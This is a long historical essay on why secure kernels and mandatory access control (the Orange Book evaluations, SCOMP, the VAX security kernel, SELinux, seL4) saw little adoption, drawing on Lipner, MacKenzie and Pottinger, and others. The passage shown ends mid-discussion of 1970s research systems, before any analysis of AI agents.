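# Why formally verified and mandatory-access-control operating systems did not reach wide use, and what that predicts for AI agents

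## What secure kernels and mandatory access control are

A secure kernel is the core of an operating system, kept small and simple enough that its builders can fully check whether it enforces its rules about who may read or change what. Under mandatory access control, an organisation sets those rules centrally, and neither users nor the programs they run can override them. Both ideas took shape in the early 1970s in work paid for by the US Air Force, which wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on one computer and let people with different clearances use it at the same time. Government and industry then spent about twenty-five years trying to turn the ideas into ordinary products. Most of the secure kernels were cancelled or sold in tiny numbers. Mandatory access control reached ordinary computers later, mainly through SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system that the US National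 Security Agency (NSA) released in 2000, but many administrators turned it off. Developers now propose the same tools for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running commands.

### What a kernel does

An operating system shares out a computer's memory, processor time and devices among the programs running on it. Its kernel is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where instructions can access any memory or device. Every other program runs unprivileged and has to call the kernel to open a file, send a network packet or start another program. Because the kernel runs with full privileges, a mistake in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a mistake in an ordinary program usually harms only that program.

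Kernel size therefore matters. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and concludes from a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines that they contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel, which comes from Heiser's own group at UNSW Sydney, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as separate unprivileged programs, so a faulty driver can fail without crashing the kernel.

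### The reference monitor

Early computers ran one person's program at a time. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the security problem to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which held several people's programs and data in main memory at once. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson studied the problem for the Air Force and focused on the threat of a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines don't stop such a person. The Air Force coped by running separate machines, or by clearing every user for the most secret item on the machine. The panel estimated that the lack of a better solution cost $100 million a year, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015).

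Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. The design divides everything in the machine into subjects, which act (users and running programs), and objects, which subjects act on (files, devices, memory, other programs). A table records whether each subject may read, write or execute each object, and the reference monitor checks every attempted access against that table. Anderson required any implementation to be tamperproof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

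If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism's decisions can't be trusted. If some programs are allowed to bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. And because there is no other safeguard if the mechanism fails, someone has to establish that it decides correctly in all cases, which is impossible if it is too big to examine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) equated "small enough" with capable of being proved correct. Testing alone was not enough. At the time, every known team of hired attackers had succeeded in breaking in, but even if one had failed, the owner would have learned almost nothing about the flaws it missed.

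Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But a program had to call the operating system for any input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not apply to every access. If GCOS itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyze completely, and attackers had already broken it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism. Part of the problem was that the hardware typically offered only two states, confined and unrestricted. A service routine that needed to reach into its caller's memory had to enter the unrestricted state even for a harmless job. Whole operating systems ended up running in that state, so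 every part of them had to be correct.

A security kernel is an implementation of the reference monitor that avoids this. The designer moves the checking out of the operating system into one small body of code next to the hardware, and the rest of the system must go through it like any other program. Anderson used the term for the software alone, but the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a grading scheme known as the Orange Book, also included the hardware. The broader definition is more useful because software cannot keep programs apart without hardware support. An early demonstration kernel, which the MITRE Corporation wrote for a PDP-11/45 minicomputer, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Later kernels were much more complex. MacKenzie and Pottinger add that a small kernel involves few programmers, which makes it easier to stop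 one of them from planting a backdoor.

The trusted computing base is a broader notion than the security kernel, covering everything that has to work correctly for the system to be secure. In a well-designed kernel-based system, it consists of the kernel and a few helper programs with special exemptions. In a conventional system, it can be the entire operating system. The Department of Defense adopted the term partly to grade products that had no security kernel.

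### Who sets the rules

Under discretionary access control, which most computers use for file permissions, the owner of a file fills in the table and may let anyone else read the file. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that the owner must also follow.

Suppose an analyst owns a file of troop movements and runs a newly acquired program that tidies up text. The program does its job, but it also secretly copies the file to a place where everyone can read it. Daniel Edwards, an NSA representative on Anderson's panel, introduced the name "Trojan horse" for such a program. Discretionary control doesn't stop it, because it runs with the analyst's permissions. The analyst is allowed to read the file and to write public files, so the operating system correctly grants both requests. Stephen Smalley, one of SELinux's creators, pointed out in iaNews (2008) that a program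 gets all the permissions of whoever runs it, however narrow its job and however doubtful its origin. Fedora's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that if that person is the machine's administrator, the program can take over the entire file system.

Under mandatory control, the file is labelled "secret", and the analyst cannot change the label. A process that can read secret data may not write to anything with a lower label, a rule that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out mathematically in the 1970s. The Trojan horse can therefore read the file but cannot copy it anywhere with a lower label, even if nobody has inspected or suspected the program. It could still leak the data by routes that access rules do not cover, such as signalling to another program by keeping the processor busy at agreed moments. The rule also stops the analyst from publishing a harmless paragraph from the file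 until someone with authority approves the release.

Mandatory access control supplements discretionary control. The Department of Defense required both for classified data. A user needed a clearance, which the system enforces on everyone, and a need to know, which the data's owner can judge case by case. Mandatory rules can also serve purposes other than secrecy. The Orange Book tied them to classifications and clearances, but SELinux mainly labels programs and files by their function, and its policy lists which may interact. Such a policy can let a web server read web pages but block it from reading the password file, even if an attacker has taken over the server and it is running as administrator.

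Most systems store the table by attaching to each object a list of who may use it. The alternative is to give each process capabilities. A capability in this sense works like a key that no program can forge: it points to one object and carries permission to use that object in certain ways. The term has nothing to do with what an AI model can do. The difference matters when a privileged service acts for someone else. Suppose a billing service may write to the system's accounts file, and a customer names that file as the place to put a report. With lists, the service's own permission allows the write, and the report overwrites the accounts. In a capability system, the write fails because the customer must supply a capability for the output file and has none for the accounts file. Heiser counts immunity to this trick among seL4's advantages over mainstream systems, all of which use lists.

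### Assurance, proof and policy

High assurance, formal verification and mandatory access control are different things, though discussions of secure systems often conflate them. High assurance means strong evidence that a system enforces its policy, whatever the policy is. That evidence can come from disciplined design and testing, and sometimes includes formal verification, which is mathematical proof. Mandatory access control is a type of policy, and a system may enforce it well or badly.

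SELinux adds mandatory access control to Linux without providing high assurance that the system enforces it correctly. The NSA described it as an example of how to add mandatory controls to an existing system and wrote that the work had not focused on system assurance. Its checks run inside the Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base includes the whole kernel, and a flaw in an unrelated driver can defeat them. The Orange Book had already placed products with security added afterwards in its lower grades, because there is little way to check such a large trusted computing base except by testing.

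seL4 is nearly the reverse. It has a code proof, a machine-checked proof that the code implements its specification, but no built-in policy. When the machine starts, the kernel gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, and whoever wrote that program decides how to divide them. seL4 enforces that division even if it is a bad one. A designer can build mandatory access control on top of seL4. LionsOS, an operating system from UNSW that runs on seL4, comes close to this because the designer fixes which modules may communicate before the system runs.

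Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer, was the first system to earn A1, the top Orange Book grade. A1 required mandatory access control and high assurance, but it required proof only that the design specification satisfied a model of security. The Department of Defense accepted an informal argument and a mapping that people could do by hand as evidence that the running code matched the specification. Drafts of the criteria had included a higher grade, A2, for a proof extending to the source code. Lipner notes that the final version reduced this to a speculative section headed "Beyond A1". Experience with code proofs in the 1970s had been discouraging. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had set out to prove the code of a kernel for Unix and stopped with 35 to 40 percent done.

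Specialists disagreed about whether a design proof was worth having. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who wrote a leading theorem-proving program. In 1985 they called design proofs a "travesty of mathematical proof" because a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that code proofs are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, that finding errors in the design brings the quickest benefit, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole product, the vendor is selling a version three or four releases later. Boyer and Moore were right about the limits of a design proof, but Neumann was arguing about where to put scarce effort. seL4 has shown that a code proof is possible for a kernel that is small and changes slowly, which answers only part of his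 argument.

### What counts as wide use

"Wide use" of a security mechanism can mean that it ships in a product many people have. It can also mean that the mechanism is switched on and enforcing, so that it refuses forbidden accesses, or that organisations rely on it to protect something they care about, using policies they write themselves. A mechanism can be in wide use by one of these measures but not by another.

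SELinux shows why the distinction is needed. According to the NSA, many Linux distributions include it, either by default or as an option. Yet Lipner wrote that, as of 2014, use of SELinux and a comparable product, Trusted Solaris, did not appear to be widespread beyond some specialised national-security work. The two statements need not conflict, because the NSA was describing what distributors include, and Lipner was probably thinking of customers who wanted mandatory control and used it. Some people received SELinux and switched it off. In a 2006 thread on the mailing list of CentOS, a free Linux distribution, titled *Saw this and thought warmly of everyone on the list*, a subscriber named Peter Farrow urged the others to "save yourself the trouble and disable it". His message doesn't show how many people did so, but a count of shipped copies would have included theirs.

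Whether the Orange Book failed depends on its goal. If it was meant to produce a rich supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory control, Lipner finds it hard to call the result anything but a failure; only one descendant of the A1 systems was still on sale in 2014. If it was meant to raise the general standard, the case for success is better, since the discretionary controls required by its middling grade, C2, are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Secure kernels also have a mixed record. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. It is enforcing in those cars, and the drivers write no policies for it. But Heiser reports that few engineers have the expertise to build on seL4 directly, and that this is holding back adoption.

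A secure system can fail because it is slow, late or confusing, or because buyers never wanted what it protected, and these causes leave different evidence. Records of evaluations and sales provide dates and numbers. Lipner's list shows that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed evaluation at any of the top three grades. Lipner blames weak demand, but the list would be the same if many buyers had been waiting and vendors could not finish their systems. The builders' own accounts give reasons, but the builders had a stake in them. Lipner sat on Anderson's panel and later worked for Digital Equipment, which abandoned a high-security product in 1990. Theory can show that a goal was out of reach for any builder. A 1976 result, for example, ruled out a general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary protection system is safe. Measurements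 can quantify lost speed or the labour of a proof, but not whether customers would have accepted either. Systems that spread can be compared with those that did not, although the two groups differ in many ways. Experiments in which people try to write security policies are the best way to tell whether users found the work too hard or simply saw no reason to do it.

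## The record of government evaluations and sales

From 1984 the US government published the name and grade of every product that passed its security evaluations. Few sales figures exist for those products, and they come mostly from interviews. The list resulted from a policy change in the late 1970s, when the Department of Defense stopped trying to commission secure systems and began grading the ones that companies sold.

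### From commissioning systems to grading them

Anderson's 1972 plan relied on the usual process for military projects, in which the government pays for research, writes a specification and invites suppliers to meet it. Lipner finds it surprising that the plan did not address the computer industry, which built products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. By the late 1970s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was helping to fund at least four secure operating systems, including SCOMP. Research contractors were building all of them, and nobody had worked out how to get the results into the products computer companies sold.

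Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and pushed for a new approach in which companies would build security into their ordinary products at their own expense, and the government would publish criteria and grade the results. Lipner could not establish what changed Walker's mind, but vendors disliked this plan less than the prospect of building to government specifications. Walker wanted the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, to house the grading center. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded the desk at this idea, then offered to take the center into the NSA. It opened there in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center (NCSC).

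A 1979 sketch of the criteria by Grace Nibaldi of MITRE required mandatory access control at every evaluated level except the lowest. The 1983 Orange Book had two classes without it, C1 and C2, because most products on the market had only discretionary controls. Each class required both security features and a degree of assurance, so a vendor could not earn a high grade by offering strong evidence about a simple product. Walker defended this bundling, arguing that it let a program manager ask for B2 without knowing what went into it. The table lists what each class added to the one below it and the number of completed evaluations from Lipner's yearly figures. Class D, the lowest, was for products that met none of the requirements above it.

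| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary access control, possibly only by group | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, clearing of storage before reuse | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | Modular design, a formal security model, a search for leaks that access rules miss | 2 | 4 |
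| B3 | A small, simple trusted computing base; real-time security alerts | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | A design proof | 1 | 3 |

The NCSC expected vendors to start with C2 systems, add labels to reach B1, and then build B2 to A1 systems as the market grew. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They were confident enough of demand to make B1 stricter late in the drafting. The 1982 draft required labels but not Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing secret data to a lower label. The final version added that rule so that application developers would face it on every labelled system.

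Moving from B1 to B2 was much harder than the names suggested. Chokhani (1992), in an account of the evaluation program, wrote that a vendor could add the features for any class up to B1 to an existing operating system, but had to design a B2 system for security from the start. A company with a successful B1 product would therefore have had to redesign much of it, or start over, to reach B2.

### Few vendors climbed

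Only Multics, SCOMP and one product for local networks had been graded B2 or above by 1990. Of the 76 evaluations through 1998, 15 were in classes B2 to A1, and some of those were for new versions of SCOMP and Secure Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers.

Richard Smith, an engineer at Secure Computing, assembled a longer series of evaluations from American, British and Australian lists. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, he writes that people had hoped early on that IBM and Digital Equipment would upgrade their standard operating systems and then do the extra work for a high grade, but "this never happened." Almost every system that completed a high-assurance evaluation became a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence agencies, and the few exceptions, such as Multics, failed commercially. In a later talk, *TCSEC*, Smith (2013) charted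 evaluations from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few products had ever changed their assurance level, so vendors generally did not move from lower grades to higher ones.

These counts are poor evidence about buyers. A product is counted only if its vendor pays for the evaluation, evaluators have time to do it, and the design passes. A system that sold 20 copies counts the same as one that sold a million. The counts don't show how many customers stayed away or why.

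The evaluation counts also lag behind events by years. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 grade in 1991 after five years of evaluation. That kind of delay helps explain why 12 of the 15 evaluations at B2 and above finished after 1990, although Lipner knows of no new projects aimed at those classes by then. Chokhani counted 16 products on the evaluated list in 1992 and another 30 in the stages leading up to it. The list grew by 17 evaluations in 1994, probably because many of those waiting products had finished. The list was therefore short in 1990 partly because evaluations were slow, and not only because of vendors' level of interest. At first the NCSC did every evaluation itself, and Smith thinks its limited staff would explain the low yearly numbers.

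### Sales and the vicious circle

Honeywell's SCOMP held the highest grade, A1, and had almost no competition at that level. It sold "under 30" copies and never broke even, according to C. Bonneau, whom Pottinger interviewed by telephone in 1993. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at best 5 percent larger than for a B3 one. Honeywell then dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

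Both figures come from that one interview, given years after the events, and the 5 percent was a forecast. But other companies acted as if they had reached similar conclusions. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix in the mid-1980s, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting firm that Walker had founded, instead of continuing to market it. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 candidate in 1990.

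MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute the weak sales to a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a demonstrably secure system took years and cost a great deal. By the time it went on sale, ordinary systems had overtaken it and were cheaper. Government buyers had asked for high security in their requests for proposals, but when they saw the choice, they tended to waive the requirement and buy the newer machine. The vendor then had to recover its costs from a handful of sales, which kept the price high and discouraged other vendors from trying. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems shrank the market further.

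The evaluation procedure accounts for much of the delay. Chokhani describes four phases. In the first, two or three evaluators judged whether the planned architecture could meet the target class. In the second, a slightly larger team advised the vendor during development. In the third, five to eight people studied the finished design and wrote a report of 100 to 200 pages for a review board. The formal evaluation came last and included its own tests and, from B2 upward, a reading of the code. The vendor had to produce far more documentation than the evaluators did.

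Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. In a 1988 entry on the program's discussion forum, someone defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". IBM's RACF, an access-control add-on for mainframes, was one of the draft criteria's own examples of a C2 product, but in 1984 it received only C1. People at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to clear old data from storage before reusing it, a step that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, where the Orange Book asked for little. Lipner reports that vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own developers did not use.

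A grade applied to one release of the software on one hardware base, so even a minor revision required a new evaluation. In 1987 the NCSC began letting vendors' own trained analysts review the changes instead, but only for systems graded C1 to B1. Systems graded B2 or higher, which took the longest to evaluate, were therefore also the hardest to keep up to date.

Networks made the problem worse. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book at the NCSC, notes that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, though many of its authors thought the principles would carry over to networks and databases (Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*). According to Chokhani, none of the standalone systems evaluated as of 1992 included a network interface, although the machines in use, from personal computers to mainframes, had network connections. Windows NT later earned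 a C2 grade, but as of 1996 it applied only to machines with their floppy drives disabled and no network connection.

The circle explains how a small market stays small, but not why it was small to begin with. If tens of thousands of buyers had been waiting, Honeywell could have spread the cost of SCOMP over them, and the price would have fallen. Yet the buyers whose demand Lipner calls limited were choosing between a late, expensive system and a current, cheap one. Nobody offered them a high-assurance system that was equally current and cheap, so the sales record cannot show whether they would have bought one.

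### Whether buyers could tell good security from bad

Economists have a different explanation for why good products fail in some markets. Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 sound ones worth $2,000 and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer picking at random should pay no more than $1,500. At that price the owners of the sound cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. George Akerlof published this argument in 1970, and it is named after "lemons", a term for bad used cars.

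Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge (not the James Anderson of the 1972 report) brought Akerlof's argument to computer security in 2001. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* held that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to missing technology, and listed asymmetric information, the problem Akerlof described, among the causes. Anderson and Moore explained that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) had already included Akerlof's paper in its bibliography, and its chapter on the market for trusted systems, *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, treats customers' lack of awareness as one of the problems.

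The lemons account and the vicious circle both predict poor sales for SCOMP, but they differ over how a trustworthy grade should affect those sales. If buyers want security but can't see it, an independent inspection solves the problem, as a mechanic's report would in the used-car market. The US government supplied one, and the NCSC's guide for vendors, *Trusted Product Evaluations*, describes the published list as indicating "the relative security merit of each computer product". If the lemons account is right, buyers should have paid more for SCOMP once they could see its A1 grade.

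Agencies wrote strong security requirements into their requests for proposals and then waived them, so they knew what they were giving up. Honeywell's marketing staff expected almost no extra sales from raising a product's rating from B3 to A1, although the list of evaluated products would have shown the higher rating to every customer. For government buyers at the top of the scale, these facts favor the vicious circle over the lemons account. They are weaker evidence about the choice between C2 and B3, where the difference in protection was far larger and no comparable sales estimate exists.

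The lemons account is more plausible if buyers could learn little from the grades. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Most of the evaluated products were presumably rated C2, B1 or a foreign equivalent, since there were few others to attack. Buyers outside the government also had to accept some grades without seeing the full evaluation report. The NCSC restricted the report on Multics's B2 evaluation to the government and its contractors, and Multicians, a site run by former Multics developers and users, obtained it only after almost thirty years.

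Another difficulty is that Akerlof's model assumes sellers know the quality of what they sell. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that security vendors are as ignorant as their customers, and calls the result a market for "silver bullets". It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey covered companies that use the controls, so it is better evidence that buyers are ignorant than that sellers are. The objection also fits vendors of A1 systems poorly, because they had spent years assembling evidence about their own products.

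One case suggests that a well-informed buyer might accept a secure system without a completed evaluation. The Standard Mail Guard, which Smith worked on, passed electronic mail between classified and less classified military networks and ran on a kernel built to A1 standards. The developers finished the proofs and tests but not the evaluation, because they had expected the NSA to pay for it and the agency was not set up to do so. The NSA adopted the system anyway, since it had followed the work closely enough to accept the argument for the system's security without a grade. The guard also did one job that ordinary products could not do safely, which probably mattered as much as the quality of the evidence.

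### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 the government tried to create demand with a national policy that required agencies processing national security information to use C2 systems. The NCSC promoted the policy under the slogan "C2 by '92". This target was less ambitious than the Orange Book's original plan, in which C2 was a starting point.

Lipner thinks the initiative worked, because the number of evaluations grew markedly and government customers eventually found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 grade. The yearly figures do show growth, but only after a long delay. Vendors completed five C2 evaluations in the three years before the policy and nine in the six years from 1987 through 1992, so the rate fell slightly. They completed none in 1991 and two in the deadline year. The number rose to six in 1994, and vendors completed 16 between 1994 and 1997. Products moved through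 evaluation slowly, so a policy announced in 1987 could plausibly have taken that long to affect the counts, but other causes could have produced the same increase.

The C2 requirement also succeeded with little effort from vendors or agencies. Most vendors submitted the standard operating system they were already selling, so agencies complied by buying what they would have bought anyway. At A1, by contrast, compliance meant choosing an older and more expensive machine. Evaluations at B1 also increased, though repeat evaluations of the same products exaggerate the trend. Commercial customers had shown by 1990 that they would not use mandatory controls. The record contains no evidence that the C2 requirement led vendors to go on to B2.

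Britain offers a partial comparison because its government, according to Smith, enforced its rules on buying evaluated products, while the American government did not. For a time, vendors had to go through a British evaluation under the European criteria, ITSEC, to sell to the British government. Of the evaluations completed in 1999 on the lists Smith studied, 70 percent were under ITSEC, even though the Americans had started first.

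ITSEC also differed in ways other than enforcement. It let vendors state which security features their products had and submit to evaluation on those, and it used commercial laboratories, which shortened the queue. It was also cheaper. One vendor informally estimated that a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s cost $2.5 million, against about $1 million for a roughly comparable ITSEC one. The British rules affected which grade vendors sought. Britain often required at least E3, a middle grade, for products such as firewalls, and most evaluations in the 1990s fell in the middle of the scale. The mandate seems to have brought products up to the required grade but given vendors no reason to exceed it.

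### The Common Criteria and the end of broad evaluation

By the mid-1990s, a company selling in several countries might have to pay for the same evaluation more than once. Windows NT, for example, went through a C2 evaluation in the United States and then an ITSEC evaluation. The Common Criteria, an international standard from 1999, replaced both schemes. Like ITSEC, it separated features from assurance, and it graded only assurance, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. By 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

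The new scheme produced far more evaluations than the Orange Book, which had produced about five in a typical year. Smith (2007), in *Trends in Security Product Evaluations*, found that the number of evaluated products doubled between 2003 and 2005 and jumped again in 2006. In a 2013 talk, Smith put the rate since then at 200 to 300 a year. The products included smart cards, firewalls and odometers for commercial vehicles in Europe. The largest group, however, was evaluated at EAL 4, which Smith says some specialists consider "barely tolerable assurance", and there were few evaluations above that level.

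Even then, most security products were never evaluated. Smith compared the lists with product reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004 and found that only 3 to 6 percent of the reviewed products had been evaluated. For firewalls, the share was closer to 20 percent. The method is rough, as Smith says, because nobody knows how many distinct security products exist. Many vendors tried evaluation only once, while a smaller group built the cost into their business and had products evaluated regularly.

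Complaints about paperwork returned too. As early as 2005, some national schemes were questioning whether the process did any good. They eventually concluded that detailed examinations and the design documents they required brought no benefit. They switched to short lists of security features and tests, written in advance for each type of product. The evaluation company atsec reports that about half of all evaluations used such a list in 2012 and that the share later approached three quarters.

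In March 2014 the US scheme, the NCSC's successor, applied this reasoning to general-purpose operating systems, the Orange Book's original subject. It announced that evaluating them broadly did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test only specified features. Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book in draft, reached a similar conclusion about the whole effort, writing that the government was never a large enough market to change how vendors built their products. The 2014 decision was based on experience with ordinary commercial systems at the middle grades, which are far too large for evaluators to check completely. Too few kernels had reached A1 for anyone to judge whether evaluating them was worth the cost.

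## What the builders of secure kernels reported

Several people who designed or managed secure kernels later wrote about why their projects ended. They knew details missing from evaluation lists and sales figures, such as what prospective customers complained about and what a manager considered before stopping the work. The fullest account is of the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment built, tested outside the company and cancelled without selling a copy.

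### The VAX security kernel

Digital conceived a security kernel for its VAX minicomputers in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favorable. Paul Karger and four colleagues described the design in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991). The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each simulated VAX ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep their existing software. The kernel enforced mandatory rules on what could pass between the simulated machines.

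A research prototype was running by 1984, but full field testing did not begin until late 1989. In the meantime, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the team kept the development machine in a locked room inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from Digital's internal network, to stop anyone from planting a backdoor. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never completed the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. An A1 grade required a design proof, so the kernel had not yet qualified, but team members were confident that it could, and they called the field test highly successful. Digital cancelled the project on 1 March 1990.

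Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling the kernel was better than shipping it "and living with an unprofitable offering." Participants gave several reasons for expecting poor sales.

Participants thought the US export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. Vendors could have sold a product to more countries if it had weaker evidence of security.

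To save development time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers within a building. Prospective users criticised the omission.

By the time of the field test, the VAX models that the kernel ran on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones. The kernel was harder to move to the newer models than an ordinary program because it depended on changes to the microcode, the built-in routines that carry out a processor's instructions. The team had made these changes because the VAX processor was not designed for virtual machines, and some of its instructions let a program see privileged settings without alerting the kernel. The groups designing later VAX processors did not adopt the changes, so the kernel could run only on aging hardware unless the team persuaded other parts of the company to support it.

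Finally, the kernel let many people share one machine through terminals, but by 1990 customers were buying workstations, which made the product look dated. Cheaper computers also weakened the argument Anderson's panel had made for kernel research in 1972, which rested on the cost of running separate computers for separate classifications. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes statements from veterans of the field. One of them, Lipner, wrote that multilevel secure systems, which handle several classifications on one machine whose users have different clearances, were painful to use, and that cheap personal computers and network connections made them hard to justify.

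Digital had plans to fix the technical shortcomings but was not convinced that sales would cover the cost. Most of those shortcomings arose because the project took so long. A kernel finished in 1985 would have run on hardware that was current at the time and competed with other time-sharing systems. The participants' accounts do not separate time spent on assurance from time spent on ordinary engineering, so they do not show that the A1 requirements caused the whole delay. Export controls would have limited sales no matter when the kernel was finished.

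### The dispute over demand

Karger and his colleagues reported significant customer demand for the kernel, whereas Lipner saw too little to justify selling it. Both could have been right. An engineer may reasonably call a few dozen keen government offices significant demand, but a manager has to ask whether sales to them would cover the cost of adding Ethernet, moving to new hardware, finishing the specification and going through a government evaluation that could take years. Offices that showed interest during a field test also might not have bought the kernel. Digital stopped the project before anyone had to pay, so there were no sales to settle the question.

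Both men had a stake in how much demand there was. Karger had helped design the kernel, so strong demand would mean that the company had wasted good work, while weak demand would justify Lipner's decision to cancel. But Lipner had also spent years promoting the technology, and his report of weak demand is more credible because it went against his own earlier hopes. He worked on multilevel systems from 1970 to 1975 and again from 1981, and in 1982 he published a paper proposing commercial uses for mandatory controls. In the statement that Neumann collected, he wrote that he didn't think anyone had ever done anything with that paper.

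Lipner's explanation has changed over time. In the 1990s he told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the hardware was late and that the system was a time-sharing product when customers were using workstations. In 2015 he wrote that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes that the Orange Book required. By 2024 he considered multilevel security impractical or insufficient for almost all applications because of its complexity and the burden on users, and thought this was probably a major reason for the lack of buyers. Finishing sooner could have avoided the problems he first described, but it would not have helped if customers disliked the controls. The later explanation draws on decades of watching similar products fail, but it is further from the events, and the one complaint from prospective VAX customers that MacKenzie and Pottinger record was about Ethernet.

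Mary Ellen Zurko, one of Karger's co-authors in 1991, later looked back at the project with Lipner, its former manager, and Jaeger. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) covers access control, layering, keeping the system small and verifying its assurance. Lipner still regards the layering, in which each level of the kernel relies only on those below it, as the project's biggest contribution. He says that Microsoft restructured Windows in the same way around the time of Windows Vista and Windows 7, which made later versions much easier to build and test. Layering therefore reached a mass market without the A1 proof or the multilevel policy.

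### Projects that stopped before there was a product

Project Guardian was the Air Force's attempt to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, around a security kernel. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned Anderson's study, organised the project and assembled its funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. Engineers from Honeywell, MIT and MITRE took part.

According to Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Honeywell turned down an earlier proposal to improve the security of Multics because it thought the system was secure enough. Karger and Schell, who both worked for the Air Force at the time, then attacked Multics to prove otherwise. They hid a disabled, harmless backdoor in the development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at the backdoor, but nobody found it for about another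 year. The report concluded that Multics had to be restructured around a verifiable kernel before it could face professional attackers.

Accounts of why Guardian ended differ slightly. Lipner, then at MITRE, recalls that senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully backed the funding, and by 1976 the arrangements had collapsed. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a problem the whole Department of Defense shared. Without their support, the project became harder to defend in Congress. Karger and Schell write that the order to stop came in August 1976 even though the work was going well, cost little by military standards and had support from users in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

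Cost looks like a weak explanation. Anderson's panel had priced its research program at $8 million, less than a tenth of what it thought the lack of secure systems cost the Air Force each year. None of the accounts cites a technical failure, but the engineers were still early in the design, before the hardest problems would have appeared. Schell (1979) later used an article in an Air Force journal to campaign for the work to resume. In it, he imagined a foreign adversary who knew that security kernels could protect American secrets and was relieved that the Americans had "recently discontinued work on this technology."

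Two research systems of the 1970s had trouble with their proofs instead. SRI began the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, in 1973 with NSA money. Its designers specified a complete operating system because they thought a kernel built for one security model would be too inflexible. The formal specification filled 400 pages. They did considerable work on proving that the specification satisfied a security model, and a little on proving the code. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that after seven years the team conceded that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because the proofs were still work that might be done some day.

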